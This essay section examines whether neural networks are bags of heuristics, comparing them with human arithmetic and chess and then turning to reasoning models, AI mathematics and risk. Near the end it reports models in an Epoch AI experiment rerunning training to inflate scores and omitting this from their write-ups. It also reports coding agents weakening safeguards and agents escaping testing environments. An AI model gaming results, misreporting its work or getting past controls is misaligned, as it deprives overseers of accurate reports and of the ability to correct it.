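*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a post from 2024, claims that a bag of heuristics is "all there is" in neural networks, and that AI can reach human-level ability and beyond just by learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them. The author is less confident in the claim about human-level ability, but expects all deep networks to rely on heuristics for the next ten years, however powerful they become. On this account, networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways that never occurred in training, and even planning could consist of heuristics.

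The author also raises the best objection, that you can break down almost anything into heuristics if the bag can be infinitely large. The post counts any simple local function as a heuristic, including a lookup or a logical "and". By that standard the fast adder is a bag of heuristics too, so the first claim can be true whether or not a network is reliable. The author also worries that researchers find simple rules more easily than complex structures, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The more testable part of the hypothesis is that people could understand each forward pass as a combination of perhaps a thousand to a million simple steps.

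One exchange about the post shows how hard it is to test the rest. A critic pointed to GPT-4's results on ciphers that move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model did unusually well with 13 places, the most common version online, which suggests a specialised rule. But it also did better with small shifts than with most large ones, which suggests a general procedure with occasional errors at each step. The author replied that a heuristic for moving one place, which the model can repeat only a limited number of times, would produce the same results, so both sides could be describing the same mechanism.

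The hypothesis is awkward for anyone who infers shallow competence from heuristics, because its author accepts that networks contain only heuristics and still expects them to become much more capable.

### Four things to check

Four questions are more useful than asking whether a mechanism is "really" an algorithm. Does it have a short description? Does it work on inputs unlike those in training? Does the model use it for other tasks? And does it control the output? Three mechanisms from the studies give quite different answers:

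| Mechanism | Short description | Unfamiliar inputs | Other tasks | Control of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's 28 addition neurons | Yes, positions on six circles | Tested only with numbers up to 100 | Months, weekdays and hours | Partial; later steps often fail |
| Othello-GPT's detectors for legal moves | Yes, one sentence covers the patterns | New games, but not larger boards | Not tested | Partial; other mechanisms can compensate |
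| The shortcut of counting links | Yes, "both points have many links" | Fails on separate chains and cliques | Not tested | Strong enough to cause those failures |

**Description length.** A short description is a sign of a general method only if the method it describes is correct. The shortcut of counting links, for example, has a shorter description than the exact method. Freeborn (2026) proposes in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a system understands something to the degree that it has captured patterns that are shorter than a list of the data and support reliable predictions. He argues that deep networks often do this only in fragments, each reliable in its own area but weakly connected to the others. Finding a long list of rules in a model also doesn't prove that the model lacks a better method. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study that searched GPT-2 twenty times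 for a small circuit that could do a task and found several working circuits with little in common.

Testing on unseen inputs can distinguish a general method from a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on those inputs. Ye and colleagues' model looked perfect on thousands of new random networks because counting links works on them. The shortcut fails on a network made of two separate groups of points with many links inside each group, because it predicts connections between the groups.

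A mechanism that serves several tasks is less likely to depend on the quirks of one, so reuse is some evidence of a general method. But models can also do closely related tasks with separate mechanisms. Queloz and Beckmann describe a case in which GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, tried to rhyme "out" with "soft", and then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. Its explanation was therefore poor evidence that it could follow the scheme.

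**Control.** A good mechanism helps little if other mechanisms outweigh it, as Rai and colleagues found in models that closed the wrong number of parentheses. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding (how accurate and general it is) from its hold (how reliably it determines what the model does). A model with deep understanding and a weak hold can get the same test score as one with shallow understanding and a firm hold. Better coordination of what a model already has could fix a weak hold but not shallow understanding.

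## Are human minds also collections of heuristics?

Defenders of AI models sometimes accept that the models run on many narrow rules and reply that brains do too. LawrenceC expects any agent with limited computing power to rely on heuristics, and Mitchell thinks people probably mix them with world models. If so, finding heuristics inside a system can't by itself show that its competence is shallow. But models and brains could both rely on heuristics and still differ greatly in how often they fail.

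### How adults add 5 and 7

Adults usually take longer to add single digits when the digits are larger. Counting would explain this, because larger numbers need more steps. *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* recounts how Groen and Parkman tested the idea. First graders took about 410 milliseconds longer for each unit in the smaller number, as expected if they counted up from the larger number, so 7 + 5 would take a child about 1.2 seconds longer than 7 + 2. For adults the difference was only about 60 milliseconds per unit, which seemed too short for a counting step, so Groen and Parkman proposed that adults remember the answers.

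Mark Ashcraft and other psychologists developed this into the standard account, in which practice links each problem to its answer in memory. This account needs another explanation for why people are slower on larger problems. One possibility, described in *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries*, is that people practise larger problems less and confuse them more, so that 8 × 6 brings to mind 56 as well as 48. LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz (1996), in *Selection of procedures in mental addition*, found a simpler explanation for the slowdown in addition. Adults often use slower methods instead of memory when the sum is above 10, and this accounts for most of the slowdown.

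*When is working memory important for arithmetic?* illustrates the main methods with 5 + 7. The percentages show how often adults in *Give or Take*, a study of mental arithmetic, said they had used each kind of method for addition:

| Method | How it gets 5 + 7 | Share of additions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Remember that the answer is 12 | 63% |
| Counting | Start at 5 and count on seven | 24% |
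| Transformation | 5 + 5 = 10, then 10 + 2 = 12 | 10% |

Children also use a mix of methods. Robert Siegler found eight strategies among five-year-olds adding small numbers, and every child used more than one, according to *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways*. In his overlapping waves theory, more advanced strategies gradually become more common, and children get better at choosing among the ones they have. Ann Dowker found that even expert mathematicians sometimes changed strategy when they met the same problem again, a result cited in *Representational change and strategy use in children's number line estimation*.

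A person's mixture of methods is not quite a bag of heuristics, because it includes general algorithms that the person can fall back on when memory fails. Counting on from 5, for example, gives the right answer without help from any other method, and counting on works for every pair of whole numbers, given enough time. The rules in Llama3-8B, by contrast, only raise the scores of some answers.

Psychologists still disagree about whether adults remember the answers to sums as easy as 3 + 2 or work them out by counting. In a 2016 experiment by Uittenhove and colleagues, 51 of the 90 adults said they almost always remembered the answers to small sums. But when the two numbers were different and neither was above 4, these adults took 46 milliseconds longer for each increase of 1 in the sum. For most slightly larger sums, the size made no difference. In *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval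 from memory or automated counting*, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) argue that people solve the smallest sums by counting too quickly to notice, and that they do this only with quantities small enough to hold in attention at once.

Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, pointed out a problem with the view that adults solve simple sums by counting. The adults tested answered 1 + 4 about 48 milliseconds faster than 2 + 3, although both should take five counts. Thevenot and Barrouillet reply that the rival model, in which adults recall answers from memory, wrongly predicts a slowdown for the slightly larger sums. Andras and Macizo (2025), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, still call the debate "heated", and their own results favour the memory model. Researchers don't yet know whether an adult who answers "5" remembered it or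 worked it out with a procedure, and interpretability researchers ask much the same question about AI models.

### Why 8 × 4 = 36 is tempting

Human multiplication is a closer parallel to the rules in Llama. *Neighborhood consistency in mental arithmetic* (Domahs et al., 2007) tested a model in which memory contains units tuned to particular problems. The unit for 7 × 4 responds strongly to that problem, weakly to 7 × 3, and hardly at all to 9 × 2. The units then activate the answer's tens and ones digits separately. For 7 × 4, the neighbouring answers 20, 21 and 24 all help to activate the 2 in 28. The answer to 8 × 9 gets no such help, because none of its neighbours is in the seventies.

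If people store the two digits of a product separately, a wrong answer with the right tens digit should be hard to reject. Domahs and colleagues showed 24 students equations such as 8 × 4 = 36 and 8 × 4 = 28. Both answers are off by 4 and are multiples of 4, but only 36 has the same tens digit as the correct answer, 32. The students found answers like 36 harder to reject. Their brain activity also differed in signals that researchers associate with memory and meaning, so the effect probably doesn't come only from reading the digits or choosing a response.

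People use quick plausibility checks as well. They reject 6 × 4 = 23 faster than 6 × 4 = 22, because a product of two even numbers can't be odd. Keha, Klotsvog and colleagues (2024) found a small effect of parity (whether a number is odd or even) even when students only had to name the colour of an equation, as reported in *Evidence for Automatic, Stimulus Driven, Arithmetic Processing of Single-digit Multiplication Problems*. The students were slower when a wrong answer had the same parity as the right one. Whether the equation was correct made no detectable difference, which suggests that the parity check can run even when the correctness of the answer doesn't affect the response.

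But these checks don't always combine as they would in a bag of heuristics. Domahs and colleagues cite an experiment by Masse and Lemaire on the odd-or-even rule and the rule that multiples of 5 end in 0 or 5. People rejected answers that broke both rules no faster than answers that broke one. Other cues did have a combined effect, such as whether the wrong answer was a multiple of one of the numbers and how far it was from the right one. Researchers can't patch activations in a person's brain as they do in Llama, so the evidence for separate rules in people is also less direct.

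### Chess masters and scrambled boards

The best-known evidence that human expertise relies on recognising patterns comes from a 1973 experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon. They showed three chess players a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it. Of roughly 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, a good amateur eight, and a beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three remembered only a few, and the master did no better than the others. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, rather than having better memories in general. Later estimates put the number of groups a master knows in the tens of thousands or higher.

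In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon combined the results of over a dozen experiments and found that masters do keep a small advantage on scrambled boards. This still fits the theory, because a player who knows a huge number of patterns will find a few of them on a random board by chance. Other researchers showed that recognition isn't enough to explain good play. Moxley and colleagues (2012) found that both experts and weaker players chose better moves after deliberating than the ones they first preferred, on easy problems as well as hard ones.

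Patterns can also mislead strong players. Merim Bilalić and colleagues (2008) gave them a position with a well-known way to force checkmate and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had seen the familiar solution said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares it used. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar solution no longer worked, strong players found the shorter one. Something similar happens in Leela's forgotten puzzles, where a rule that usually works overrides a better move that the system could find.

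The chess network seems to depend on patterns more than people do, because its play dropped closer to amateur level when the pieces started on shuffled squares. Grandmasters also play this version of chess, and they stay above amateur level. But they have minutes to look ahead, while the network has one forward pass, so a fair comparison would give the grandmasters only a second or two per move.

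### One good reason can beat many

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman popularized the term "heuristic" in psychology in the 1970s. In one experiment, they gave students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in the opposite order. The right answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result too little, a shortcut called anchoring.

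Anchoring is a broader heuristic than the rules inside Llama or Othello-GPT. It can affect estimates of almost anything, whereas the Othello-GPT neuron for A4 responds to one move and two occupied squares. So research on human biases shows that people take shortcuts, but not that their minds consist of thousands of narrow rules.

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, objected to the pessimistic interpretation of this work. He describes the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules that suit particular environments. You can use one of these rules, Take the Best, to judge which of two cities is larger. You go through clues, such as whether a city is a capital or has a major football team, from most to least reliable, and stop at the first one that favours one city. Karlan (2021), in *Reasoning with heuristics*, reports that Take the Best did better than six rival methods on questions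 about cities.

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the rule more widely in 1999, on 20 sets of data about subjects such as house prices and school dropout rates. They compared it with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together:

| | Correct on the data used to set it up | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Take the Best | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 77% | 68% |

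Regression fitted the original data better, but partly by fitting quirks that didn't recur in new data. This counts against the idea that a crude rule must generalise badly. But it does little to defend large bags of heuristics, because Take the Best is a short procedure that ignores most of the information, and a network with thousands of rules is closer to the opposite. Karlan also accepts that human heuristics lose accuracy outside the environments they suit, so step 2 of the sceptical argument is partly true of people too.

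### Can a brain do without rules?

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that minds consist of many small processes, none of them intelligent. For example, a child's ability to build a tower of blocks depends on simpler processes that find a block, pick it up and put it down, none of which involves understanding what a tower is. The book explains how mindless parts could add up to a mind, but its theory has little experimental support, so it can't establish how brains work.

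*Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) argues that brains learn by adjusting vast numbers of connections to fit vast numbers of examples, without looking for a simple rule behind them. On this account, the brain handles a new case by interpolation, relying on its similarity to past cases. The paper compares this to evolution, which fits animals to their surroundings without any understanding of either.

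Their main demonstration uses a small artificial network with about 180,000 weights. They trained it on 10,000 points from a sine wave, a regular curve that repeats forever, with *x* between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points within that range as well as the sine formula did, but failed outside it. They then trained the same network on a curve from −15 to 15 that followed the sine wave only in the middle and varied arbitrarily elsewhere. This time the network predicted new points across the whole range, whereas the sine formula would have failed outside the middle.

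On this view, people seem flexible largely because their experience covers so much. Hasson and colleagues use faces as an example. People know roughly 5,000 faces and recognise them in almost any light and from almost any angle, but they do worse with faces from ethnic groups they rarely see. A network trained only on Western faces would have the same weakness.

This shows that direct fit could explain a lot of human perception, but not that brains use it. The simulations in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* suggest that direct fit is a workable way to learn to see, but this too is only a claim about what is possible. Fitting data can also produce a compact rule, as it did in the small network that adds on a clock. Hasson and colleagues don't extend their account to everything people do. They think that careful reasoning, which lets people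 discover laws of nature and deal with very unfamiliar situations, grows out of direct fit in a way nobody yet understands.

### Paper, practice and blocked roads

A person who doesn't remember the answer to 4,738 + 3,519 can add the numbers column by column on paper, without having to keep all the digits and carries in their head. Even without paper, people change methods when a problem gets harder. In *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network*, a study of harder multiplication, participants said they had remembered the answer to 24% or 45% of problems without a carry, depending on the type. With a carry, this fell to 6% or 13%, and they calculated the rest.

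People can also find a general method after very little practice. *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025) describes a 1979 study by Anzai and Simon of one person who was new to the Tower of Hanoi. In four attempts with five discs, this person went from a selective search to planning, and then to a rule that works for any number of discs, which is to start by moving everything above the bottom disc. The sample is only one person. By comparison, Othello-GPT needed millions of games to learn rules that you can explain to a child in a few minutes.

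That comparison somewhat favours people, because the child already knows about boards, turns and colours, while Othello-GPT started from nothing. This explanation doesn't apply to the gap between people and language models. Hasson and colleagues cite estimates that a child hears several million words a year, which comes to about 100 million by the age of 20. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much language. People also learn from seeing, touching and acting, but the gap is still very large.

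A driver who finds a road blocked will normally go round the block, but the Manhattan models trained on shortest paths went wrong after even a few detours. Nobody seems to have run the same test on people. The driver also has an advantage, because she can see the street signs and notice that she is lost, while the models had to track their position from the list of moves alone.

### Do human limits lead to abstraction?

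Mitchell doubts that people can learn as many specific rules as an LLM can. She guesses that limits on working memory, speed and energy, together with a changing environment, push people towards more general, abstract models. She adds that we may need to constrain machines in similar ways.

Hasson and colleagues warn against assuming that the brain is short of computing resources. It has over 100 trillion adjustable connections, more than 12,000 times the number of weights in Llama3-8B, although a connection in a brain and a weight in a model aren't equivalent. This conflicts less with Mitchell's argument than it seems to, because the limits Mitchell describes are mostly on how much a person can process at once, while the number of connections is more relevant to how much a person can store.

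Arithmetic gives her argument mixed support. Counting and transformation need more working memory than retrieval, because they involve keeping track of steps. A limited working memory should therefore push people towards memorised answers. On the standard account, children do begin by counting, which is a general algorithm, and gradually replace it with remembered answers. The small network that learned to add on a clock went the other way, from memorised answers to a general method.

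Mitchell's argument works better for larger numbers. No child could practise every addition with a sum up to 1,000, and it is much easier to learn the sums of single digits and how to carry.

It is less clear that limits would help machines. Queloz and Beckmann cite research suggesting that larger models tend, if anything, to generalise better than smaller ones. One proposed reason is that extra capacity lets them learn rare tasks that smaller models neglect in favour of common ones. The kind of limit probably matters, since training that removes memorised answers, as in the clock network, differs from having fewer weights.

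### Doing, explaining and correcting

Queloz and Beckmann see a further difference between people and models in how reliably related abilities go together. A pupil who can explain column addition and find the mistake in someone else's sum can usually do the sum too, and normally follows the method he or she describes. But Claude described carrying the 1 when it had added in another way, and GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme it failed to follow. A good explanation is therefore weaker evidence of skill when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person.

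They call the human correlation noteworthy but imperfect, and give no figures for its strength. There are good reasons to think it is imperfect. They cite a study by Rozenblit and Keil, in which people felt sure they understood familiar mechanisms until they had to explain them. If Thevenot and Barrouillet are right, adults who say they remember that 3 + 2 is 5 are wrong about their own method. Brain damage can separate the abilities more sharply. In 1982 the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described a doctor who, after a stroke, could no longer reliably recall simple sums but could still explain what the operations meant.

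Like AI models, people probably have separate mechanisms for doing and explaining, but they usually coordinate them. Queloz and Beckmann describe this coordination as an achievement that often depends on tools and other people. For example, someone with a patchy memory of Kepler's laws might explain them to a child, try to predict a planet's position on paper, notice a mistake, and revise until the explanation and the prediction agree.

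Language models may be able to close some of this gap. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2026 study by Venhoff and colleagues, who compared a model trained to reason in writing with the base model it came from. The trained model used a few kinds of reasoning step, such as planning, checking and backtracking, and the base model could already perform them. When the researchers added a simple program that chose the next kind of step and adjusted the base model's activations to match, most of the difference in performance disappeared.

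### Similar parts, different reliability

The comparison between brains and models holds best for fast, automatic answers. Both seem to combine stored facts, patterns and rough checks, and both make errors that reflect this, such as a wrong answer with one correct digit. Using heuristics therefore doesn't show that a model's competence is shallow, since by the same reasoning a chess master's would be shallow too. The likeness is loose, though, because people don't always combine their rules by adding them together, as a model does.

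Even if people and models both rely on heuristics, it doesn't follow that models are as reliable as people, or less reliable. Llama3-8B adds numbers up to 300 in a single forward pass, and few people could match its accuracy at the same speed. People's main advantage comes after the first answer, when they doubt it, try another method or work it out on paper. Comparisons should therefore match a model that can write out and check its steps with a person who can do the same, and a model limited to one forward pass with a person who must answer immediately.

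## Do the findings limit what AI can do, or how dangerous it could be?

Nearly all the evidence for bags of heuristics comes from models that had to answer in a single forward pass. Llama3-8B had to produce 158 as one token, and Leela's network had to pick a move without its search program. Most of these models were also small or several years old. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often work as agents that can run programs, read the results and try again. The last two steps of the sceptical argument, that human-level AI is far off and that we can dismiss the risk of a catastrophe, are about these systems and their successors.

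### Multiplying with and without paper

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give the rule that a model has to follow, in some form, if it multiplies two numbers without writing anything down:

digit in column k = last digit of (products that belong in column k + carry from the column before)

For 12 × 34, the ones column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which leaves 0 and carries 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 plus the carry, or 4, so the answer is 408. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 single-digit products, and the fourth digit from the right already depends on ten of them.

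Written out, 12 × 34 breaks into easier steps: 12 × 4 = 48, 12 × 30 = 360, and 48 + 360 = 408. Whatever a model writes becomes part of its input, so the next forward pass can use the 48 without computing it again. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) found that writing out the steps helps small transformers because each step only multiplies by a single digit.

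*Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) splits the work into smaller steps. To multiply 5,847 by 2, the model starts with 7 × 2 = 14, writes 4 and carries 1, then takes 4 × 2 + 1 = 9, and so on up to 11,694. No step needs more than the multiplication table and a one-digit carry. A model whose rules were reliable only for calculations that small could still double a number with hundreds of digits, as long as it kept track of its position. The general algorithm would then be in the written procedure, and the forward passes could rely entirely on heuristics.

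The catch is that errors build up. If each step is right 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps is right from start to finish only 37% of the time. But suppose something catches every wrong step and the model gets one more try. Two failures in a row happen once in 10,000 steps, and the whole chain now succeeds 99% of the time. (This assumes that the second try is independent of the first. That is optimistic if a narrow rule caused the error, since the same rule may cause it again.)

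A model can use tools to check its work and to do some of it. It doesn't need to be able to multiply two numbers if it can write a short program that does. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every line follows from the ones before, so a model can fail a thousand times and still end up with a correct proof. People have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, but they don't have to trust how the model found the proof.

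Bai and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to do the written steps internally. They trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers, first with the steps written out, then with more and more of them removed until only the question and answer were left. It got 100% right without writing any steps. With ordinary training, the same network and a 12-layer one each got less than 1% right. The middle digits, which depend on many products of individual digits, were the hard part, as in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*.

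In the successful network, attention heads in the first layer pick out pairs of digits and store information about their products at earlier positions, and the second layer retrieves the information it needs. So at least for this task, the obstacle was the training, not the architecture. This is evidence against the architectural half of Nikankin and colleagues' suggestion that better arithmetic may need changes to both. Bai and colleagues say that making the network bigger doesn't help, but they also cite a model with two billion weights that reached 95%, so size may matter more than their comparison suggests.

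### Inside models that reason in writing

Interpretability researchers have only recently begun to study reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of steps. The most informative study so far is *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), which Queloz and Beckmann cite on coordination. It covers nine pairs of models, each a reasoning model and the base model it came from.

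The researchers sorted each reasoning model's sentences into five to 15 kinds of step, and for each kind they found a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step. Wherever the two models would have chosen different next tokens on a maths problem, the researchers added the vector for the step the reasoning model was taking.

How much this helped depended on how the reasoning model was trained. Four of the models were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards results instead of supplying worked solutions to copy. The vectors closed about 76% of the performance gap for these models, although the researchers steered only 5% to 12% of the tokens. They closed 11% of the gap for four others, which had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has,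 while imitation gives it new ones. They call what reinforcement learning adds "heuristics", so on their account a model can become much better at mathematics by learning better rules of thumb about what to do next.

However, the reasoning model had to run alongside the base model throughout to show where the two disagreed and what kind of step came next. The experiment is good evidence that the base model can carry out the steps, but it doesn't show that knowing when to take them is simple.

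Other findings are mostly consistent with this. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that adding a direction from a base model's activations to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, meaning that it dropped one approach and tried another. Adding the same direction to the base model had no such effect. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) used a similar method to increase or decrease how much models backtracked and tested examples. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) recovered a substantial part of the gain from reasoning training with one trained vector at one layer.

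A different kind of model does its extra steps internally, without writing them out. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) followed such a model as it answered multiple-choice questions. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer and later switched to another. In 72% of these switches, the answer it abandoned was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% by chance. The first answer therefore often looks like the result of a shallow rule that later computation overrode. Only 52% of the switches ended on the right answer.

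None of this explains how a reasoning model carries out a single step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) says that researchers can trace circuits only for individual examples, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) says that tracing them for long written reasoning takes a lot of computation. The first paper also cites work by Dutta and colleagues in which models followed the written procedure and used shortcuts to solve the problem at the same time, with the two routes meeting in the later layers. So each step could still come from a bag of heuristics, and the written steps may not have produced the answer.

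### What happened to the plateau

AI kept improving at mathematics after the Wall Street Journal column suggested, in the spring of 2025, that AI performance might be levelling off. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that a few years ago people mocked the best models because they couldn't multiply reliably. By the middle of 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

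Then models began to solve problems that no one had solved. In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. That conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, so the proof settles both. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models.

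djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. One might suspect that AI is mainly good at hunting for counterexamples, where brute persistence pays. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

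A model can fail at most of the problems it is given and still be very capable, if the problems are hard enough. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined 372 results that OpenAI released on a single day in October. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so the model made some progress on 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372, or roughly 6% of the problems posed. A mathematician who solved 6% of the open problems put to them would be the best in history, even though a calculator with that success rate would be useless. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. Each result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly to cost $100 to $1,000.

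These problems had no known solutions, so the models can't have just retrieved the answers. Either the models have something better than narrow rules, or narrow rules generalise much better than step 2 of the sceptical argument implies once a system can combine them, search and check the results. Which explanation is right matters little for judging the models' competence.

The proofs are little help with the question of mechanism, because apparently nobody has published an account of what happened inside the models that found them. OpenAI released its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 results. People also contributed to some of the work. Alpöge is a mathematician, and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working with Alpöge on fluid equations, says that OpenAI took up their method for Navier–Stokes after hearing about it. OpenAI denies having seen their work.

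### Research without a proof checker

AI research is a harder test, and the results are much more mixed. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report an experiment by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. It compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

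Fable 5 found nothing that improved performance. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after accounting for how much its method slowed training and excluding gains from rerunning the same experiment. Newer models that already knew the human method also fell short, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem.

OpenAI measured how its own researchers use agents. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the share of tasks that agents finished without human help varied widely:

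| Task | Share finished without help |
|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 46% in October, 23% in March |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 35% in October, 13% in March |
| Watching training runs for problems | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

The rise since March is probably real, but its size is uncertain. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). In an earlier report under the same main title, OpenAI wrote that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Models also seem to fall short in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

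Systems that can prove the local smoothing conjecture still struggle with these tasks. One plausible reason is that a proof checker shows quickly and with certainty whether a proof is valid, while a training experiment is slow, expensive and noisy. Fallible steps produce a reliable result only if something catches the bad ones. That explanation fits a system made of heuristics fairly well, but it would also fit a careless system with excellent algorithms. The Epoch AI experiment also tested only one invention, and Owen and Bye think recent models score far better on it than models would have a year ago.

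These results are a fair objection to taking the proofs as a sign that AI can now do everything, but they don't support the idea that its abilities have a fixed limit. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from tests by the evaluator METR that the skills relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

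### From mechanism to danger

How much harm an AI system could do depends on what it can do or help someone else do, and only indirectly on how it computes. If narrow rules kept AI permanently bad at, say, breaking into computer systems or designing its own successors, that would be a reason to worry less. The studies of arithmetic and Othello don't establish such a limit, and in mathematics any limit is evidently above the level of most professionals. An AI system also doesn't have to be broadly competent to be dangerous, because a person who wants to misuse it needs it to be good at only one harmful task.

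Narrow rules can also be dangerous when they fail. Queloz and Beckmann describe a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case. The model scores 95% on a test of medical diagnosis, but it could do that while relying heavily on shortcuts. The doctor can't tell how well it has done on similar patients, because which patients count as similar depends on the disease she is trying to identify. She is asking because the case is unusual, so she relies on the model most where shortcuts are most likely to fail.

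Competent work with unreliable reporting may be worse. When the two models in Epoch AI's experiment got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye don't know whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence, but in any case a person had to check everything.

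Safeguards may be bags of heuristics too. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests from examples, much as it learns to add, and that behaviour could fail on unfamiliar requests while its other abilities still work. No tool can confirm that a model will refuse everything it should, the way a proof checker can confirm that a proof is right. OpenAI has already had related problems. EconoTimes reports that two of the company's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, and that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from testing environments. These reports don't identify the mechanism, but they show that an agent can be unreliable and still capable enough to get past its controls.

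When a mechanism has many overlapping parts, it is also hard to make it safe by removing some of them. Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury that works in relays, where other jurors would take over if some stayed home. If a dangerous skill has the same kind of backup, switching off the circuit researchers have found for it may leave the skill largely intact.

### Would a bag of heuristics have goals?

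Many of the worst scenarios involve an AI system that pursues one goal consistently, over a long time and against human resistance. A more hopeful argument is that a system made of many competing rules might be too disorganised to do this. Queloz and Beckmann give this some support when they note, in passing, that the mixture of mechanisms complicates talk of a model's intentions as well as its understanding.

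The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein made the best-known version of the case in a 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He asked one group of people to rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another to rank them by how coherently they pursue a single goal. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey was small, informal and based on opinion, so its results are suggestive at best.

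Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had argued nearly the reverse in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). An agent that will pay to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A ends up where it started, but with less money. Agents with inconsistent aims waste resources in this way, so whatever makes a system more effective should also make its aims more consistent. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can avoid such losses without the complete, consistent preferences that the argument requires.

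The heuristics findings don't settle this dispute, because narrow rules can serve a goal. Leela's network contains a jumble of rules about captures, checks and safety, and it still plays to win. An agent's goal can also come from outside the network, such as from an instruction that the model rereads at every step or a score that it can check. In Epoch AI's experiment, both models kept raising their scores after they had stopped making progress on the actual task. It is hard to say whether such a system has a goal, but it kept working towards the wrong target, and people had to read the transcripts to find out.
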